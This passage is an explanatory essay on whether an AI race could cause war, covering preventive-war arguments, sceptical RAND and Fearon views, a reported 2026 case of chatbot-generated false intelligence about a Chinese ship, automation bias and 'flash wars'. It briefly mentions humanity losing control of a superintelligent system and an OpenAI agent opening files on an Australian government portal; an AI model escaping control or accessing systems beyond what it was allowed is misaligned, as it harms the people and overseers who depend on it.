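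Brundage thinks the usual reasons to consider such a war unlikely are weaker for AI. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on concepts such as mutually assured destruction, along with diplomacy, contacts between armed forces and confidence-building measures. Positions in the AI industry can change within weeks or months, so governments might come to believe they were about to pass a point of no return before they had developed any such arrangements. He also predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

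The belief can be dangerous even if it is false. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if no AI system could carry out such a strike. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, likewise expects the preventive motive to depend on how fast leaders think their state is declining, how far behind they think it will fall and how likely they think a later war is. Fearon's model takes *p*₂ as known, but real leaders have to guess it, and a guess that power will shift sharply against them has the same effect as a real shift.

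Another part of Brundage's chapter weakens his argument that a race invites preventive war. He expects other states to stay close behind the United States, because AI companies cannot yet stop skilled state hackers from stealing their work. Those states would be limited mainly by the computing power they have to run the stolen systems. A government that expects to steal the leader's systems has less reason to bomb them, though it may still feel threatened if the leader can run thousands of times as many copies.

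### Why the premises of a race may defeat it

Katzke and Futerman's title refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI. The trap is that the assumptions that make a race to superintelligence seem necessary also make it extremely dangerous. War is one of three dangers, and the other two would remain even if no rival attacked.

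One risk of racing is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it becomes both more likely and more damaging if superintelligence is as powerful as the argument for racing assumes. A system that could defeat every army on Earth would also threaten the state that built it. To gain such a military lead, its abilities would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to develop methods of control. Competition would also draw money and people away from that work.

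A race could also endanger the liberal democracy that advocates of an American project want to protect from Chinese authoritarianism. A system that could overpower foreign armies would let the few people who controlled it overpower everyone else at home too. A racing government would develop it quickly and in secret, without the public oversight that might prevent this.

Katzke and Futerman think the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained too. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 10 is better than 2, and race if it expects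 its rival to race, because 1 is better than 0.

With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice if a state thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if its inspections were far from perfect. They also think that shared fear of the war a race could start may be enough to enforce the treaty.

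Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on the low value they give to racing alone. If a government values racing alone at 12 instead of 2, it will race whatever its rival does. They justify the low value by pointing to the dangers the winner would face. Aschenbrenner would dispute it, because he thinks a comfortable American lead would leave time to make the system safe and then set the rules for everyone else.

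In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence would carry a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. But if the project also carries a 15 per cent chance of provoking a ruinous war, the total chance of disaster from building rises to 23.5 per cent (1 − 0.85 × 0.9), and holding back becomes the better choice. The threat of preventive war can therefore discourage a race, provided that governments take it seriously before they start.

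*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But if restraint suits everyone, it should be fairly easy to arrange. Fearon discusses a game of the same form, the stag hunt, in which each of two states would attack only if it expected the other to. He doubts that a handful of states would fail to solve it if coordination were their only problem, since they could talk. If governments keep racing after talking, some probably either do not believe that superintelligence is so dangerous or think they can win safely.

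### Doubts among those who warn of war

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn that a race could cause a war. The other two risks in their title are that the United States loses the race and that humanity loses control of the winner's system. They expect AI to make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count its abilities as they count missiles. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. If an AI system began to improve itself rapidly, one side might also appear to be gaining a decisive lead.

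Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would start a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States doing that. Researchers at the RAND Corporation also judge a preventive attack unlikely.

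Fearon's model partly supports these doubts. It assumes that B is certain of the coming shift in power. If B instead thinks the rival has only a one in four chance of ever achieving dominance, *L* must exceed 16 rather than 4 to justify a war costing 8, even when B would not suffer *L* after a defeat. Scepticism about superintelligence therefore makes a preventive attack much harder to justify. Rendall and colleagues point out that the same scepticism may also lead governments to neglect the risk of losing control.

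They still do not rule out war. In the Cuban missile crisis the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, because leaders could no longer dismiss the danger as science fiction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that states in that situation would threaten sabotage rather than war, a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

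Rendall and colleagues also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, even if China and the United States never fight over a data centre. Such a war seems more plausible than an unprovoked strike on American territory. The dispute already exists, both governments have military plans for it, and Taiwan's chip factories would give each side another reason not to back down.

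They doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public actions and statements. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese bid for dominance through superintelligence. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China.

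If they are right, the risk of a preventive attack by China is probably low for now. A government that does not expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world has little reason to risk nuclear war to stop it. Public statements that the winner will dominate everyone else could change Beijing's view, even if American politicians make them only to win support for spending at home.

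## The view that war over AI remains unlikely

Several specialists on war have examined the danger of a preventive attack over AI and concluded that it is small. Most accept that AI could become very powerful and that a government might fear its rival's progress. But they think attacking a well-armed rival would still look like a bad way to deal with that fear.

### Attacks to prevent a monopoly and attacks to keep one

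Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine how rapid progress towards AGI would affect international politics, leaving aside whether AGI is technically feasible. They identify the variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply them to three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

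The second finding is that if the United States built AGI first, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than the Chinese attack that Katzke and Futerman fear, though both would remain unlikely.

Fearon's model of shifting power suggests that a state trying to prevent a rival's AGI monopoly may be less willing to fight than a state trying to keep its own. A state whose chance of winning is about to fall from 80 to 50 per cent will accept a war that costs up to 70 per cent of everything at stake. If its chance is about to fall from 50 to 20 per cent, it will accept a cost of only 40 per cent, because it has less to gain by fighting now. A state with a monopoly also knows what AGI can do, while a state that wants to prevent one has to act on a forecast. But the leader may fear only losing its lead, while the state that is behind may fear domination. If it thinks domination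 would be bad enough, it will be more willing to fight than the leader.

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps the conclusion but compares preventive "attacks" instead of wars, a term that also covers a raid on a data centre that never grows into a war. To the paper's question of whether the race makes war more likely, Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, answers "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". It describes a dilemma for people who advise governments, since officials who understand how much AI could change the world may also be more willing to attack.

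### Six ways AI could lead to war

Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak considered a wider set of dangers in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. RAND, where all four work, summarises the six ways as follows:

- A state gains a large military or economic advantage from AI and sees new opportunities for aggression.
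- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI reduces the human and material costs of war, so leaders are less reluctant to start one.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders turn public anger against a foreign enemy.
- An AI system takes a military action that nobody intended.
- AI tools give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

The four researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly, because leaders tend to manage crises instead of escalating them and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures reduce the risk further.

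The argument from nuclear deterrence is most persuasive against the first three dangers. An army of drones may spare the attacker's soldiers, but it does not protect the attacker's cities from retaliation. Deterrence gives much less protection to a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. If AI reduces what an attacker would lose by fighting such a country, it narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war. A government looking for a foreign enemy to distract its public could also choose a weak one. The article's conclusion about major wars is therefore easier to defend than a similar claim about wars in general.

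The last two dangers depend more on human oversight. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* expresses confidence that AI will not start a nuclear war soon, citing US law and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Mueller also thinks the historical evidence strongly suggests that wars do not start by accident.

But a human in control can still make bad decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that in a crisis, current systems could worsen leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argues that this kind of danger has already arisen between nuclear powers.

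### Why a lead in AI may not bring dominance

In an essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon applies his thinking about war to AGI. He argues that a country with nuclear weapons could lose the race to AGI and still be extremely dangerous to invade.

Fearon's main example is North Korea. It has less than half the population of South Korea, 7 per cent of that of the United States and 2 per cent of that of China, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its arsenal makes an invasion very risky. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make North Korea stop developing its own. Fearon expects a country that grows much richer through AGI to face the same limit.

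He compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful wrestler usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal. China or the United States could therefore still refuse demands that threatened its existence, even if its rival led in AI. If both governments understand this, they have much less reason to start a preventive war.

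A lead in AI would change this only if it made a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence possible, and Fearon thinks both unlikely. He is more worried about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. States might also respond to better AI with new weapons and riskier ways of deploying them, even if they could still retaliate.

One objection is that a superintelligent system might find a way to win that no human has thought of. Fearon compares this reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, there would be no defence against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy every AGI project. Racing to build it would make little sense, because people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

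His reply shows that unlimited assumptions are a poor guide to policy, but not that every dangerous capability is impossible. He admits, for example, that he does not know what a state could do against an AI able to brainwash or blackmail its leaders, though he thinks such a system would create much bigger problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

Fearon is less reassuring about territory that is not vital to a nuclear power, and about countries without nuclear weapons. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and the first army to use AGI well might make similar gains. Better targeting could also help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

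He guesses that AGI would favour the defence overall once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. Hacking could also make both sides less sure that their own systems would work, and so less willing to start a complicated operation. Experts misjudged the effects of rifles and railways, so this guess supports the sceptical view much less strongly than the argument about nuclear retaliation does.

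He expects the larger dangers to come from terrorists who use AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, and from propaganda that destroys trust within countries.

### Why fear may not lead to an attack

Mueller's essay in the same collection points out that a race to AGI causes a war only if it gives leaders a new motive to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and they then decide that force would serve them better than the alternatives. Most writing about AI and war concentrates on the motive, but many governments have had a motive to attack and did not. Wars between states are rare, especially in the past 80 years, even though hostility between them is common.

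Chinese leaders might not want to attack even if they thought the United States was about to build AGI. They could let the Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that the US government could control a system built by a private laboratory.

A government that fears an attack can try to discourage it in three ways. It can protect its data centres and spread them out so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive through cooperation and openness. Mueller thinks governments should combine these approaches but warns that they can conflict. For instance, a country can reassure its rival by leaving its AI industry open to attack, but doing so undermines any effort to protect that industry.

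Mueller's argument is weakest for small or secret attacks. China could not bomb American data centres without the United States knowing who did it, but it might sabotage equipment or corrupt software undetected. Threatening to retaliate does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous. Such attacks may be too limited to achieve much, but they could start a larger conflict if traced. Mueller adds that major wars often begin when clever leaders with fairly good information make poor decisions, and he does not expect AI to change that.

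He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This is difficult for the US government, because AI companies have much more influence than it does over what people believe about AGI, and they attract investment by making large claims.

### A faster race as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps also rejects the idea that AGI must make war more likely, but for a different reason. In her essay for the collection, she argues that the main danger comes in the years before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba while each was deeply uncertain about the other.

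A faster race could shorten that period. Kreps assumes that governments could see some signs of progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power developers use. They could then adjust their expectations step by step instead of assuming the worst. Once AGI existed, it might also help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

This argument depends heavily on openness. Kreps acknowledges a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Openness also does little to solve a commitment problem, so her proposal would work best where the danger came from misunderstanding. In the same collection, Miles Brundage expects speed to make crises more likely, because competitors will neglect safety and security.

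Kreps's view is also in tension with the other sceptics' hopes for gradual change because, if she is right, slow progress leaves more time for dangerous mistakes.

### The slow spread of AI through armies and economies

A new AI system does not immediately change the balance of power. Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant plan for a swarm of drones. Someone still has to build the factories, organise production and fit the drones into an army, which takes thousands of small decisions. The people making them have different interests and keep information from one another, and greater intelligence cannot remove all their disagreements. He suspects that the biggest military benefit would go to the country that used AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient. That would depend more on the quality of its government than on its AI.

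Armies also have to change how they fight, which they cannot do just by installing software. A RAND report to which Burdette contributed, described in MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), advises the US military to use AI in ways that exploit large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command", in which junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders.

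RAND (2026) describes the competition over AI as five related races, including races to develop AGI, turn AI into military power and adopt it throughout the economy. A country that loses the race to AGI could still do better in the others. RAND also warns that accidents and misuse could offset much of what a country gains from AI, so the fastest adopter may not benefit most.

The slow spread of AI makes preventive war less likely because, in Fearon's model, a rising state can compensate its rival for small losses as they happen but may be unable to make up for a large, sudden one.

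### How the argument fares at the pace of 2026

The contributors to the 2025 collection expected AGI at different times. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s and thought armies, economies and governments would then need more than a few years to absorb it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expected AGI in five to ten years. AI's progress in mathematics, programming and hacking during 2026 makes Kreps's range look too long and makes Mueller's estimate less certain.

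Fearon's central argument applies whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048, because a country that can destroy its attacker's cities is dangerous to invade. He does think an earlier arrival could be more destabilising, partly because governments might panic.

The argument that AI will spread slowly has held up less well, particularly for cyberattacks. Drones and submarines still take years to build, but a program that breaks into networks doesn't require a new factory. The OpenAI agent that opened files on an Australian government portal didn't use any new military hardware. AGI might also speed up its own adoption, since Mueller defines it to include systems that improve themselves and create new applications.

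Slow diffusion also does less to prevent a raid than to prevent a full war. A declining state can put off a full war while its rival slowly adopts AGI. But if destroying a data centre would help only before AGI exists, the state has to decide whether to bomb it before then, however long armies take to use the technology.

Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each important stage of AI development at nearly the same time, so that none leads for long enough to reshape the world. They add that a state in the lead would hesitate to exploit its advantage because it would be unsure how large the advantage was or how long it would last. Copying and espionage make it plausible that rival states will have similar AI designs at nearly the same time. It is less certain that they will be able to do as much with them, since a country with far fewer chips can run far fewer copies of a system.

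Disbelief in superintelligence is perhaps the sceptics' least secure premise. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. But China watches American development closely, and each visible advance could weaken those doubts. If Chinese leaders changed their minds only when an American system was nearly ready, they would face the sudden shift in power that is most dangerous in the model. Mueller advises against overselling AI, but the US government habitually calls AI in general "super intelligence".

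The sceptics' strongest argument is that even a frightened government would need an attack that worked. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives three reasons to doubt that threats to strike AI projects are credible: there could be hundreds of targets, intelligence about them would be unreliable, and there would be no clear threshold for acting. Faster progress would make the intelligence less reliable and the threshold less clear. The attacker would also face the response of a nuclear power whose AI programme might have survived.

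Mueller's more recent advice also applies whatever the pace or course of AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces. Such preparations would make a large attack less tempting, but a government in a hurry might still try sabotage it thought was untraceable.

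## The view that military AI makes war by error more likely

Some researchers worry less about a government deciding to start a preventive war than about mistakes in military AI setting off a war that no government wanted. They argue that a system misreading a cargo list or a radar echo could be enough, even without superintelligence or a race to build it.

Karl Mueller is probably right that wars rarely start by accident, in the sense of starting without anyone deciding anything. But leaders can decide to use force because they believe something false, or because they think they have no time to check whether it is true. AI could contribute to this in four ways. It could produce false intelligence, make people less likely to check a machine's output, react to the other side's machines before anyone can intervene, or put leaders under pressure to delegate decisions or strike first.

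### False intelligence

Chatbots sometimes "hallucinate", meaning they produce statements that sound credible but are untrue. People can also use AI to deceive on purpose. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, cite research on deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings. People could use a deepfake to fake a provocation, hide who was responsible for an attack and leave governments less time to decide how to respond.

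The accused state may find it hard to correct the mistake. If the United States wrongly believes that a Chinese ship is carrying parts for nuclear weapons, China will deny it. But China would also deny a true accusation, so the denial proves little. Fearon describes a similar problem with private information, though in this case the state that holds the information has nothing to hide.

### The Chinese ship

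Something very like this reportedly happened in spring 2026, during the Iran war. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed it on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

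Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, found that the analyst had used AI to produce it, and discovered the mistake. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

The account rests on anonymous sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people described the planned interception and that two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the region, also did not immediately reply to questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

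The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's judgement, and nobody knows how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. It calls the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time.

An older case supports this calmer reading. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found no such chemicals. China was angry but did not use force. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, since a shot on deck could have killed someone. Even then, both governments would have had strong reasons to stop the fighting from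 spreading.

### Which checks failed

The analyst either did not check the chatbot's answer against the original intelligence or checked it badly. Using AI again to format the report made the error harder to notice. Ynetnews points out that military decision-makers are used to relying on reports in the standard format. A reader might have doubted an answer copied from a chatbot. Commanders began planning an operation before anyone found out how the analyst had reached the conclusion.

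Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. Different parts of the US military and intelligence agencies use different tools with different safety standards.

People caught the error in a review shortly before the operation. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits "more experienced analysts", a detail missing from other accounts. It is unclear why they looked again. The case is fairly reassuring if the military always reviews the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but much less so if somebody just happened to have doubts.

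The Americans also had time, because a cargo ship is slow and they could choose when to board it. A false warning of incoming missiles would leave only minutes for the same kind of review.

One source said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. More are likely because so many people use these tools. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that within five months, more than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel had used GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and had entered tens of millions of prompts. Most were probably for harmless office work, but if even one prompt in a million led to a false report that reached commanders, there would have been dozens of such reports.

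Chinese academics treated the incident as a reason for the two countries to cooperate. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng (2026) that AI's advantages create risks when militaries put speed ahead of verification.

### Automation bias under time pressure

Speed is one of the main reasons armed forces want AI, but checking its output takes time. If an analyst has to reread every intercepted message behind a chatbot's answer, the chatbot saves little work. Analysts are constantly tempted to check less, especially after the tool has been right many times.

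Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. The officials also worried that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too much.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that automation bias will change as a technology matures. At first, people often trust a new system too much and stop looking for errors. Later, the system may improve faster than its reputation, so people trust it too little. On this account, the danger is greatest when armed forces adopt a system widely before learning where it fails. In January 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy to remove barriers to military AI and make it available to about three million military and civilian staff.

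Time pressure makes the bias worse because people in a hurry rely more on intuition. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a target may have time to do little more than accept the machine's recommendation. Pledges to keep humans in control do not help much if they lack the time or information to disagree.

It would be especially hard to trust AI to detect a nuclear attack. Developers can train a system to recognise cats from millions of photographs, but they have no comparable record of nuclear attacks. They would have to use simulated data, and nobody could be sure how well the system would work in a real crisis. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

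### When machines react to machines

People had time to intervene in the ship incident, but they might not if autonomous weapons on both sides were reacting to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, calls this danger a "flash war". He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes.

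An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped stop that fall. Armed forces fighting each other have no similar authority above them to order a pause. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer similarly warned that the autonomous weapons of two hostile forces could respond to each other, or to a false signal, and escalate a crisis before commanders could step in.

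Suppose two navies send uncrewed vessels to patrol the same waters. One navy's vessels jam any radar that locks on to them. The other navy's vessels fire at the source of any jamming. Both rules seem defensive, but together they turn a routine radar contact into an exchange of fire. Neither navy could easily find the problem in advance, because each keeps its own rules secret.

Jervis's reasoning about arms spending applies here, with seconds in place of years. If each side responds to an attack with another half as large, the exchange soon dies out. If each response is 20 per cent larger than the last and takes one second, the attacks are more than 200 times as large after half a minute. Weapons would run out long before that, so a flash war would at first involve only the forces nearby. Governments would still have to decide whether to send more, but they would have already lost ships or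 aircraft and would not know whether the other government had ordered the attack.

No flash war has happened. Kempkey and colleagues reported in August 2026 that no one had fielded fully autonomous swarms but that the components were maturing quickly. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia modules that recognise targets near the end of their flight. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone video and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week.

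The United States and China are both automating parts of their armed forces. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 to see how China wants to use AI in areas such as command, surveillance and targeting. The Chinese navy is adding an algorithm to a frigate, the *Qinzhou*, to reduce blind spots in its air defence, according to Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). Giving the ship a better view of incoming aircraft is very different from letting a machine decide to fire. Analysts quoted in the article think China is being selective about its military uses of AI.

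### Pressure to delegate or strike first

Fast weapons can change what leaders do even if the weapons work perfectly. A government may fear losing a conventional war, or its leaders, before it has time to decide how to respond. It might then adopt launch on warning, firing nuclear missiles when sensors detect an attack rather than after the first explosions. It might also authorise lower-ranking commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons.

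The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this kind of emergency. By most accounts, it would notify the general staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that transmitted the order to fire. Experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

Delegating the decision to retaliate can give leaders less reason to fire on an uncertain warning, because they can be sure that their forces would retaliate even if those leaders were killed. But if the system fails, there may be no leader able to stop it.

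Speed can also make a surprise attack more rewarding. In the earlier example, two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If the first to strike wins 55 per cent of the time, striking first is worth 45 and being struck first is worth 35, while an even settlement is worth 50. A state that expects an attack with probability *q* can expect 50 − 15*q* from waiting, so striking first is better only if *q* is above one third.

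If faster weapons raise the first striker's chance of winning to 58 per cent, striking first is worth 48 and being struck first is worth 32. The state now does better to strike first if *q* is above one in nine. Both sides would still prefer an even settlement to war, but faster weapons make false intelligence more dangerous, because a much weaker warning of attack is now enough to make a frightened government strike.

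The example fits a conventional war better than a nuclear one, in which even the side that struck first could be destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that governments confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI, because they can safely wait. A government that fears losing its nuclear forces in a surprise attack has more reason to automate.

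The article also gives reasons to expect caution. Leaders want to control escalation themselves, and armed forces want weapons that work, so they test them thoroughly. The US Air Force, for example, decided against flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew on nuclear missions. Russia, however, has described an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo called Poseidon, though its status is disputed. These reasons for caution are strongest for nuclear weapons and do less to prevent mistakes with drones or intelligence reports, which armed forces use every day under looser rules.

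### How smaller wars can draw in great powers

Most research on AI and war concerns direct conflict between great powers. Kempkey and colleagues ask whether such a conflict could also start from smaller ones, including civil wars, proxy wars (in which outside powers back opposing sides) and wars between a great power and a weaker state. The Iran war is one of these smaller conflicts, and it could have brought the United States into conflict with China through the ship incident.

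They divide the direct path to a great-power war into four steps: a smaller war breaks out, great powers join opposing sides, this creates pressure to escalate, and attempts to calm the crisis fail. Multiplying the rates at each step gives the risk. Suppose there are 60 smaller wars, close to the 61 state-based conflicts that researchers counted in 2024. If a fifth of them draw in opposing great powers and a quarter of those produce a dangerous crisis, there are three such crises. If governments defuse 99 per cent of crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.03. If they defuse only 95 per cent, it is 0.15, five times as many.

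These figures are invented, but they show why a small loss of control over crises could matter so much. Kempkey and colleagues think AI could affect several of the steps. AI makes involvement cheaper and easier to deny, so great powers may join more wars. Autonomous weapons might hit a great power's forces by mistake. Fake recordings and shorter decision times could make the resulting crisis harder to calm, although AI might also improve early warning and communication.

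Smaller wars can also raise tensions without escalating. Governments can use them to test AI weapons, and rival governments may respond by building more. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange lessons from the war in Ukraine. Kempkey and colleagues are confident that such wars spread military AI, but much less sure that this makes a great-power war more likely.

The strongest evidence against the direct path is the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in dozens of wars, and none led to a direct war between them. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the two governments avoided one by successfully managing a serious risk. Both had hours to make decisions, ways to communicate and a shared understanding of which actions could lead to nuclear war. They also had some distance from the forces they backed, which helped contain the fighting.

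The record is too short to settle the question. If there had been 40 such wars, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, the chance of no superpower war would still have been 45 per cent. The record also looks less peaceful if China counts as a great power, since Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea.

Using proxies can even prevent escalation by letting a great power pursue limited aims while denying involvement. Russia's confrontation with NATO became much worse in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine openly instead of relying mainly on proxies. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that smaller wars probably do increase the risk of a great-power war as AI improves, though perhaps only slightly. Their case for AI's effect depends mostly on reasoning about mechanisms, because there have been few wars in which to observe it.

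### False alarms before AI

People and simpler machines made dangerous mistakes long before modern AI, as American intelligence did with the *Yinhe*. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms from US early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. None led to war, so it is fair to ask whether AI adds much to the danger.

The best-known false alarm is the Soviet one that Stanislav Petrov reported as a malfunction in September 1983. The system showed only a few American missiles approaching, and he later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more. If he had reported an attack, war would not have been certain, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But they would have had little time to decide, and tensions were very high that year.

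The early-warning system did not use machine learning, so the case shows that nuclear false alarms can happen without AI. It also shows how much can depend on a person who is willing to doubt a machine. AI could remove that protection in two ways. A government that trusted its warning system completely might reduce the number of watch officers or take them out of the decision. Or an officer in Petrov's position might trust the system too much to question it.

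AI might also produce fewer false alarms, but that would make people safer only if officers kept checking the alarms carefully. Suppose the officers who assessed those 1,152 American alarms had a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance of accepting at least one would have been about 1 per cent. If a better system cut the number of alarms to 115, but officers trusted it so much that they became 100 times as likely to accept each one, the chance would rise to about 11 per cent. If they stayed as careful as before, it would fall to about 0.1 per cent.

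## The view that AI could make war less likely

Some writers hope that AI will reduce the risk of deliberate war as well as the number of false alarms. It might help governments predict how a war would end before they start one, strengthen defenders, or put machines in danger instead of soldiers. It might also make countries so rich that conquest is not worthwhile, or give democracies a lead that nobody dares to challenge. These hopes rest on different premises, some of which conflict. For example, uncrewed weapons are supposed to help by reducing what countries lose in a clash, while growth is supposed to help by increasing what they would lose in a war.

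### Forecasts of who would win

AI could make secrets less dangerous by combining satellite images, intercepted messages and simulated battles into a better estimate of how a war would go. In the earlier secret-weapon example, A demanded at least 70 and B would concede no more than 60. Suppose AI helped B's analysts discover the weapon, and they cut their estimate of B's chance of winning from 50 to 25 per cent. B would then concede up to 85, and any split giving A between 70 and 85 would avoid the war.

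There is some evidence that better information makes war less likely. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke reported in 2021 that states with reconnaissance satellites were significantly less likely to be involved in disputes that killed many people. But countries that can afford satellites differ from others in many ways, so the satellites may not be the cause. Satellite images can also show how many tanks a country has, but not how well their crews would fight.

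*Algorithmic Stability*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that algorithms are likely to support deterrence if they reduce uncertainty. It also suggests that a system trained on past crises would correctly treat war as rare. Such a system would be unlikely to predict imminent war just because a rival had sent up more surveillance aircraft. It might also be slow to recognise a real attack for the same reason.

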